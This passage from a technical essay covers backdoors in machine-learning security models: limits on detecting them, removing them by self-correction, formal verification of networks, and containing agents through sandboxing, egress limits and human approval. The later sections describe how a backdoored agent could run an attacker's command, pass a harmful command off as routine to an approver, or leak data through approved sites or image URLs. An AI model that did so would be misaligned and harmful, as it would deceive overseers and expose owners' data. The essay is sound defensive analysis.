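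Decision trees have a much faster defence, which is to count how many features the tree checks for each input. Suppose every feature is a yes-or-no value, both values are equally likely, and no path checks the same feature twice. Only about one input in a million reaches any given leaf that is 20 checks deep, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one input in 1,000 needs 20 or more checks.

Now suppose the attacker's tree differs from the original on at most one input in 2<sup>40</sup>, or about a trillion. The trigger follows one path in each tree, and the two trees also disagree on every input that gives the same answers as the trigger along both paths. For so few inputs to be affected, the two paths together must contain at least 40 questions. The original tree's path almost certainly has fewer than 20, so the attacker's has more than 20. A defender who raises an alarm at 20 or more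 questions will almost always be right.

Real files don't have equally likely, independent features, and this proof covers a single tree, whereas a gateway's model may combine 500 trees. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar checks would work for other functions that are constant within regions, perhaps even with realistic inputs, but they haven't proved it.

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for every program. The attacker obfuscates the program so that the defender can't tell that it treats one input as a special case. A large enough neural network can implement any such program, so no efficient defence works for every neural network either. This does not show that an attacker could hide a backdoor in the same way in a network produced by ordinary training.

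### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The owner of a model can also try to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues propose averaging the model's score over many copies of the input with random noise added. If scores run from −1 to 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, the averaged scores of two inputs at distance *D* differ by at most about 3.84*D*/σ. With σ = 10, a trigger of size 1 can move the averaged score by at most about 0.38, whatever backdoor the model contains. But more noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows σ can use a larger trigger.

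Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, add that an attacker who targets a particular input can corrupt the model's answers to all nearby inputs, so averaging those answers returns the corrupted answer. Their method avoids inputs near the target and builds on an old idea for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, so that results wrap round after 99, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To work out 20 + 30, a user picks a random number, say 71, and asks the program for 20 + 71, which is 91, and 30 − 71, which is 59. The user then asks for 91 + 59, which is 50. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so if the user repeats this with many random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly correct.

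The same approach works for a model that predicts a quantity close to a linear function of its features. The user combines the model's answers to several random inputs and never uses its answer to the suspicious input. Each query on its own looks like an ordinary input, so a backdoor that affects only rare inputs is almost never triggered.

The linear and polynomial methods need only black-box access and make no assumption about the model, but they assume that the true relation between features and answers is close to a linear function or a polynomial. A third method covers certain yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few features. It produces a whole clean model, while the linear and polynomial methods clean one answer at a time, which takes less computation. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no method can work without some assumption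 of this kind.

The cleaned answers are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor, but any particular answer may still be wrong. It is unclear whether a mail gateway would meet the proof's conditions. Drebin's linear model caught most Android malware, but that only required its score to fall on the right side of a threshold most of the time. The linear proof has a stronger requirement, that the true answer be close to a linear function of the features. An owner who knew that such a simple relation held could also train a fresh model on trusted data, so the method is worthwhile only where it takes fewer resources than retraining.

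### What an auditor may conclude

An auditor with only black-box access to a model from an untrusted trainer can't certify that the model has no backdoor, however many tests it passes. The signature construction works for every kind of model, so this limit applies to the gateway whichever model it uses.

An auditor with white-box access can draw different conclusions depending on how the trainer made the model. If the model uses random features or a fixed random first layer, the trainer could hold a backdoor key even if the weights look normal, so the auditor should ask who generated the random numbers. If the model is obfuscated, the auditor should ask for the unobfuscated version.

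For an ordinary network with all its layers trained and its weights visible, nobody has proved either that an attacker can hide a backdoor from every efficient test or that some test would always find one. The auditor can report which tests the model passed and which kinds of backdoor those tests are known to catch, but should not write that the model is free of backdoors.

Scanning is still worth doing because most known attacks on working models use poisoned data or edited weights without cryptographic protection, and a scanner has a fair chance of catching some of them. A trigger that an auditor has found and confirmed is solid evidence of a fault, even if other backdoors cannot be detected.

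## Proving and limiting what the program can do

An auditor who cannot rule out a backdoor can still establish facts that hold whether or not there is one. For some questions, a solver can prove that the model answers correctly on every input of a certain kind. An analyst can also read the host program and work out the worst that could happen, whatever the model outputs. If that is unacceptable, the owner can restrict what the program may do.

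### Asking a solver about the toy network

To verify a model is to prove that a stated property holds for every input in a region, or else to find an input that breaks it. The toy network with the planted exception flags a file when this value is positive:

*f* = ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) − 10 ReLU(*a* − *b* − 0.9)

Suppose the analyst wants to be sure that the program flags every file whose *a* + *b* is at least 1.02. The extra 0.02 excludes files so close to the boundary that rounding could change the verdict. The solver looks for a counterexample, meaning a file with *a* and *b* between 0 and 1, a sum of at least 1.02, and *f* at or below zero.

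A ReLU neuron is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. Once the solver assumes a setting for both neurons, *f* becomes a linear formula, and standard methods for linear constraints can answer the question.

| *a* + *b* − 1 | *a* − *b* − 0.9 | *f* | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | *a* + *b* − 1 | None, because *f* is at least 0.02 |
| on | on | −9*a* + 11*b* + 8 | Yes: (1, 0.05) gives −0.45 |
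| off | off | 0 | None, because *a* + *b* would be at most 1 |
| off | on | −10(*a* − *b* − 0.9) | None, for the same reason |

The solver returns (1, 0.05) or another file in the thin triangle without anyone having to guess the trigger. If somebody deletes the neuron behind the exception and runs the solver again, it finds no counterexample in any of the cases, which proves the property for infinitely many files.

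### How bounds cut down the cases

The number of cases doubles with each neuron that could be on or off. A verifier avoids most of these cases by first calculating the range of values that can reach each neuron, much as Thrun's method for extracting rules did.

In the toy network, suppose *a* is at most 0.85. The input to the neuron behind the exception is then at most 0.85 − 0 − 0.9 = −0.05, so that neuron is off. The other neuron is on because the sum is at least 1.02. The verifier has only one case left to check, and it has no counterexample, so most of the square is verified in one step. If *a* is above 0.85 and *b* is at least 0.1, the exception neuron's input is at most 1 − 0.1 − 0.9 = 0, so it is off again. In the small box that remains, where *a* is above 0.85 and *b* is below 0.1, the input ranges from −0.15 to 0.1, so the neuron could be on or off.

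The verifier can now split the problem into two cases, or it can try to avoid the split by replacing the ReLU with a straight line that never falls below it. For an input *z* between −0.15 and 0.1, that line is 0.4*z* + 0.06. The network subtracts this neuron's output, so using the line gives a value that is never higher than the true *f*. If this low estimate stayed positive throughout the box, the property would be proved there without a split. Here it falls to −0.9, so the verifier has to split, and it then finds the counterexample.

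Verifiers repeat this cycle of bounding and splitting until they have covered the whole region, found a counterexample or run out of time. The difficulty depends mostly on how many neurons stay undecided, so checking a small region of inputs to a large network can be easier than checking every possible input to a small one.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Earlier tools had handled only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Their algorithm, Reluplex, starts from values that may violate some of the ReLU relations and repairs the violations one at a time. It considers a neuron's active and inactive cases separately only when it has to. They used it on 45 networks with 300 ReLU neurons each, from a prototype system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions.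 They proved, for example, that the system never gives the all-clear when another aircraft is close enough and on a collision course.

### Forests and support vector machines

Tree ensembles are also hard to verify in the worst case. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved this by turning 3-SAT, a known hard problem, into the problem of finding an input that an ensemble gives a positive score. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "*p* or not *q* or *r*", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. Each clause becomes a small tree that outputs 1 if the clause holds and minus the total number of clauses if it doesn't. With 13 clauses, an input that satisfies all of them scores 13, and an input that breaks one scores 12 − 13 = −1. Finding an input with a positive score therefore solves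 the 3-SAT problem. Each tree makes only three comparisons, so the problem is hard even when the trees are small.

A single decision tree is easy to verify. Each leaf corresponds to a box of inputs, defined by the comparisons on the path to it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, measure the distance from a given file to each box whose verdict differs from the file's own. The shortest distance is the smallest change that alters the verdict. The time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

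For a forest, the verifier has to pick one leaf from every tree and check whether some input can reach all of them. Such an input exists exactly when every pair of the leaves' boxes overlaps. In the toy forest, the "flag" leaf of the tree that tests only *a* overlaps with the "pass" leaves of the other two trees where *a* is above 0.5 and *b* is at most 0.25. The forest passes those files by two votes to one, but some of them, such as (0.9, 0.2), have a sum above 1.02, so the forest fails the same test as the network.

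A model with 500 trees of 64 leaves has up to 64<sup>500</sup> combinations of leaves, although most can't occur because their leaves don't overlap. Kantchelian and colleagues gave the problem to a general optimisation solver, using a yes-or-no variable for each comparison and constraints that link the comparisons to the leaves. The solver finds the exact smallest change that alters the verdict, but *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) notes that this can take up to an hour for one input. Chen, Zhang and colleagues instead compute a lower bound, a size below which no change can alter the verdict. On a 200-tree model that reads handwritten digits, their method took 12.6 seconds per image, against about 10 minutes for the exact one. It proved for 78% of the test images that no change of up to 0.2 in each pixel would alter the answer.

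A verifier can find a linear support vector machine's lowest score in a region without searching. It sets each feature with a positive weight to its lowest value and each feature with a negative weight to its highest. If the toy machine scores files by *a* + *b* − 1, and *a* is at least 0.6 and *b* at least 0.5, the lowest score is 0.1, so the machine flags every file in the region.

With a curved kernel, simple ranges become too wide because the same feature appears in every term. For example, if *x* lies between −1 and 1, subtracting the range of *x* from itself gives −2 to 2, although *x* − *x* is always 0. Ranzato and Zanella (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, track which features each term depends on and collect the remaining error in one extra term. In their example, with four support vectors and two features that can each move by 1, simple ranges put the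 score between −9.23 and 12.74, which is too wide to show whether the verdict can change. Their method gives a range of 0.20 to 3.07, which proves that it can't.

Ranzato and Zanella proved that changes of up to 0.03 per pixel would not alter how a Gaussian-kernel machine classified any of the first 100 test images of handwritten digits. Their method took at most half a second per image. An existing verifier could prove the same robustness for about 80% of images on one neural network and 10% on another. Part of the gap is due to the tools, because a failed proof doesn't mean that a counterexample exists.

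### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Researchers have held an annual competition for neural-network verifiers since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182. α,β-CROWN combines the straight-line bounds described above with splitting and runs on graphics processors.

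| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 | 150 |
| Components of databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | 194 | 194 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
| Traffic-sign readers with mostly one-bit weights | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 45 | 36 |
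| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |

The collision-avoidance questions, which concern the same family of networks that Katz and colleagues studied, originally took from seconds to days to solve, and some runs never finished. Three tools have now solved all of them, with a limit of 116 seconds per question.

The malware result is the most relevant to the mail gateway, but the questions were fairly easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that never splits cases, settled 149 of the 150. *Case Study* (2024) had already applied verification to detecting malware and to sorting it into families.

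Small vision transformers were harder to verify than the much larger VGG-16 because transformers contain more kinds of non-linear arithmetic. The transformers were cut down to two or three layers, and no network in the competition came close to the billions of weights in a language model.

Verifiers also make mistakes. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists depends on the tool being correct. NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers, nnenum gave 58, and the winner gave one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. The people who set those questions had removed the ones with easily found counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT had also given ten wrong answers elsewhere. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, gave no wrong answers. Developers at Stony Brook University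 wrote it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that another program can check, which would matter to anyone relying on these results for security.

Rounding can also invalidate a proof, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while the program uses floating-point numbers. The network can therefore behave differently from what was proved very close to a decision boundary. The competition checked every counterexample in one fixed version of the ONNX Runtime library, but a different version could round differently. A malicious trainer could try to hide behaviour that appears only because of rounding. An analyst can guard against this by requiring a margin, as with the 0.02 above, and by running every counterexample in the actual program.

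### Writing down what counts as malicious

The main obstacle for security is that the analyst has to state the property as a formula. "The aircraft never gets the all-clear when another is close and on a collision course" is easy to state in terms of distances and speeds. But "the gateway never delivers malware" is hard to state because nobody has a formula for malware, which is why the developer trained a model.

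Many verification questions avoid this problem by starting from one known example. The analyst takes a malicious file that the model flags correctly and asks whether any small change to its features would make the model miss it. The answer covers only files close to that one, but a backdoor trigger may change the features a lot, and the next malicious file may look nothing like those the analyst checked.

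Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, propose properties that hold for all inputs and still don't require a definition of malware. They include the following:

- Monotonicity: raising a chosen feature never lowers the score.
- Stability: changing one chosen feature, by any amount, moves the score by at most a constant *c*.
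- High confidence: if the model is at least, say, 98% sure that an input is malicious, changing only features that cost an attacker almost nothing can't make the verdict harmless.

These properties can expose a planted exception without anyone knowing the trigger. The toy network is not monotonic in *a*, so a solver checking whether the score can ever fall as *a* rises would find two files for which it does. This check involves two copies of the same network, which the competition's older question format could not express directly. The 2026 version can, and four tools answered all 50 of its monotonicity questions about the collision-avoidance networks by finding a violation.

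If CylancePROTECT's model had been monotonic in the features that the added game text affects, that text could not have made malware look safer.

A developer can also train a classifier to have these properties. Chen, Liao and colleagues train a classifier, have a verifier look for a violation, retrain with a constraint that rules out that violation, and repeat until the verifier finds none. Their first classifier for websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency rated a site with three background worker threads as less suspicious than an otherwise identical site with one, and one round of retraining fixed this. Their detector of spam accounts on Twitter satisfied five properties at once. Its detection rate was 5.4% lower than that of an ordinary boosted-tree model, and its false-alarm rate was 0.1% higher. These classifiers are a new kind of model, a sum of logical rules. Proving such properties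 for a large neural network is harder because most of its neurons remain undecided when the proof must cover the whole input space.

A model can satisfy all of these properties and still contain a backdoor. A monotonic gateway could have given one family of malware a low score from the start, leaving no dip for a solver to find. A solver can also return counterexamples that no real file could produce, such as 500 suspicious strings in a 10-byte file, unless the analyst adds constraints that exclude them.

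Cryptographic backdoors also limit verification. If the model contains a signature check, a correct verifier cannot prove a property that the backdoor violates, but finding the counterexample would require forging a signature, so the verifier would run out of time. For backdoors that are undetectable even with white-box access, no verifier can quickly prove such a property for honestly trained models either, because it could then be used to distinguish them from backdoored ones. An unfinished verification therefore doesn't show whether the property holds.

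### Analysing the code and the model together

Earlier experiments showed that general symbolic execution tools could fail on even small networks. One remedy is to have the symbolic execution tool treat the model's output as an unknown and list the conditions on that output that lead to each branch. A network verifier then checks whether the model can produce an output that meets each condition.

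Suppose a branch in the gateway forwards the company's mail to an outside address when *f* is between −0.46 and −0.44. Symbolic execution finds the branch and its condition. The verifier can then search for an input that scores in that range and return (1, 0.05), which scores −0.45. The analyst now knows that the branch is reachable and roughly what the triggering attachment looks like. Building a real attachment with those features is a separate problem, because the feature-extraction code discards most of the file.

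Neuro-symbolic execution combines the two steps in one tool. When it reaches code it can't express as constraints, it runs that code on many inputs, trains a small neural network to imitate it, and then searches for an input that satisfies both the ordinary constraints and the network. If the program already contains a neural network, the search could use it directly, without the imitation step. The search usually follows the network's gradient towards a solution, much as training does. An analyst can confirm any input the search finds by running the program on it, but a failed search doesn't prove that no such input exists.

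Developers can also rewrite some of the surrounding code as extra layers of the network. One set of competition questions covers networks that plan the output of power stations, and each network includes the equations for checking power-grid limits. Another set merges a controller, the physics of the system it controls and the safety conditions into one file. This approach doesn't work well for some database indexes, which use one network to choose which of several others to consult, because existing verifiers handle that choice poorly or not at all. The competition questions for these indexes use one larger network instead, so the proofs are about a different model from the one a database would use. An analyst who needs assurance about the product can't make that substitution.

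Vehicle is a specification language for connecting proofs about a network to proofs about the program around it. The analyst states a property in the program's units, such as the number of strings in a file, even though the network may receive that number scaled to between 0 and 1. Vehicle translates the property into a form that a network verifier can check. Once the verifier proves the property, Vehicle passes it to a proof assistant, software that checks mathematical proofs, so the analyst can use it in a proof about the whole program. This approach gives the strongest assurance of the methods here, but the analyst has to write a formal description of the host program and prove most of it by hand, so it suits an aircraft controller better than a mail filter that changes every week.

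### Treating the model's output as untrusted

An analyst who can't prove anything about the model can assume that an attacker chooses all its answers, then work out what the program could do as a result. Ladner and colleagues include a warning from the team behind the database questions that such networks' outputs "can be arbitrary" and may cause unexpected problems in the systems that use them.

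Security analysts already handle data from the internet this way. In a method called taint tracking, they mark the data as untrusted, follow it through the code and check every place where it reaches a sensitive operation, such as opening a file or running a command. This requires only the host program's code, so analysts don't need to know how the model works internally.

The mail gateway uses the model's score in a single comparison that decides whether to deliver or hold the file. The model's output can't make the gateway do anything else, such as leak mail or run a command. In the worst case, the gateway delivers all malware or holds every attachment. Delivering all malware is about as bad as having no filter, and the company can reduce the damage by running another scanner. Holding every attachment is disruptive, but people would notice within hours.

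Small differences in how the score check is written can change whether the gateway delivers a file. A faulty or malicious model could return "not a number", a special value that computers produce for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. Every "less than" or "greater than" comparison with that value is false. The gateway as described would hold the file, because it delivers only files that score below 0.5. If the programmer had written "hold the file if the score is 0.5 or more, otherwise deliver it", the gateway would deliver the file.

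The bound also depends on the model being only data. If loading the file can run code, or if a crafted file can exploit a flaw in the inference engine, the attacker can do more than choose scores. The analyst has to check the model file first and follow any other path by which the model's values reach the program. The bound holds wherever a wrong answer comes from, including the hardware. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) put the harmful logic in the chip, and the model tested clean on its own.

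| Program | What the model's output decides | Worst case if an attacker chooses the output |
|---|---|---|
| Mail gateway | Whether to deliver or hold a file | All malware gets through, or no attachments do |
| Magika in Gmail | Which scanner examines a file | Malware goes to a scanner that misses it |
| Assistant that summarises mail on screen | Text that a person reads | The summary misleads the reader |
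| Agent with a command line | Commands that the computer runs | Anything the agent's account can do |

Even the summarising assistant can leak private email if the window that shows its summary automatically loads images from web addresses. The model can put the text of an email into an image's address, and the reader's computer will send that text out when it requests the image.

Taint tracking quickly shows that the agent's model output goes straight to the most sensitive operation, running commands. A backdoor such as Lazarus therefore only has to make the model write the attacker's command. Reading the host program more closely won't reduce this worst case, but a developer can reduce it by replacing free-form commands with a fixed list of actions and having the host program check every argument. For example, the agent may write files only in one folder and send mail only to colleagues.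 The malware CLOSEDQUORUM was easy to analyse because it had commercial models choose from a menu.

### Containment

If the remaining worst case is unacceptable, the owner can limit the program from outside. These limits don't depend on recognising a backdoor, and most are standard practice for any program people don't fully trust.

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. After loading the model, the part of the gateway that runs it only needs to receive a list of numbers and return one. A developer can put that part in a separate process that, once the model is loaded, has no access to the mailboxes, the network or the disk. Malicious code in the model file, or a flaw in the inference engine, would then give an attacker control of a process that can do little more than return a wrong score. A video-conferencing application like the one in IBM's DeepLocker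 needs the camera and the network, but if it can't access the user's documents, ransomware released inside it can't encrypt them unless it also breaks out of those limits.

Isolation applies the same idea to an agent. The agent can work in a container or virtual machine that holds a copy of the files it needs and no passwords or access keys. If it runs a destructive command, the owner discards the copy. The owner also has to review the agent's work before moving it out, because a backdoored agent could write a vulnerability into the code it returns.

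Allowing outbound traffic only to a short list of approved addresses would defeat the best-known agent payloads, which download a script from the attacker and run it. It would not stop a command that deletes files directly. An attacker may also be able to send data out through an approved service, such as by having the agent post it to a public page on a code-sharing site that the agent needs for its work. An owner can reduce that risk by letting the agent read from such a site but not write to it.

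The owner can require a person's approval for actions that are high-stakes or hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The host program has to enforce this, because a prompt instruction to ask first is only more input to the model, and a backdoor can override it. The person should also see the exact command, not the agent's description of it, because a backdoored model can describe a harmful command as routine.

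Approval works only if requests are rare enough for people to read them. Someone who gets a hundred a day will probably start approving them without reading them. Even to a careful reader, a command that downloads and runs an installer looks normal. Making actions reversible reduces the need for approval, which is one reason for a mail gateway to hold suspicious files instead of deleting them.

Each restriction also makes the agent less useful. An agent that only edits code in a copy of a project loses little by working in isolation. An agent that administers a company's servers needs the permissions that would make a backdoor disastrous, and the owner may reasonably give that job to a person or an ordinary script.
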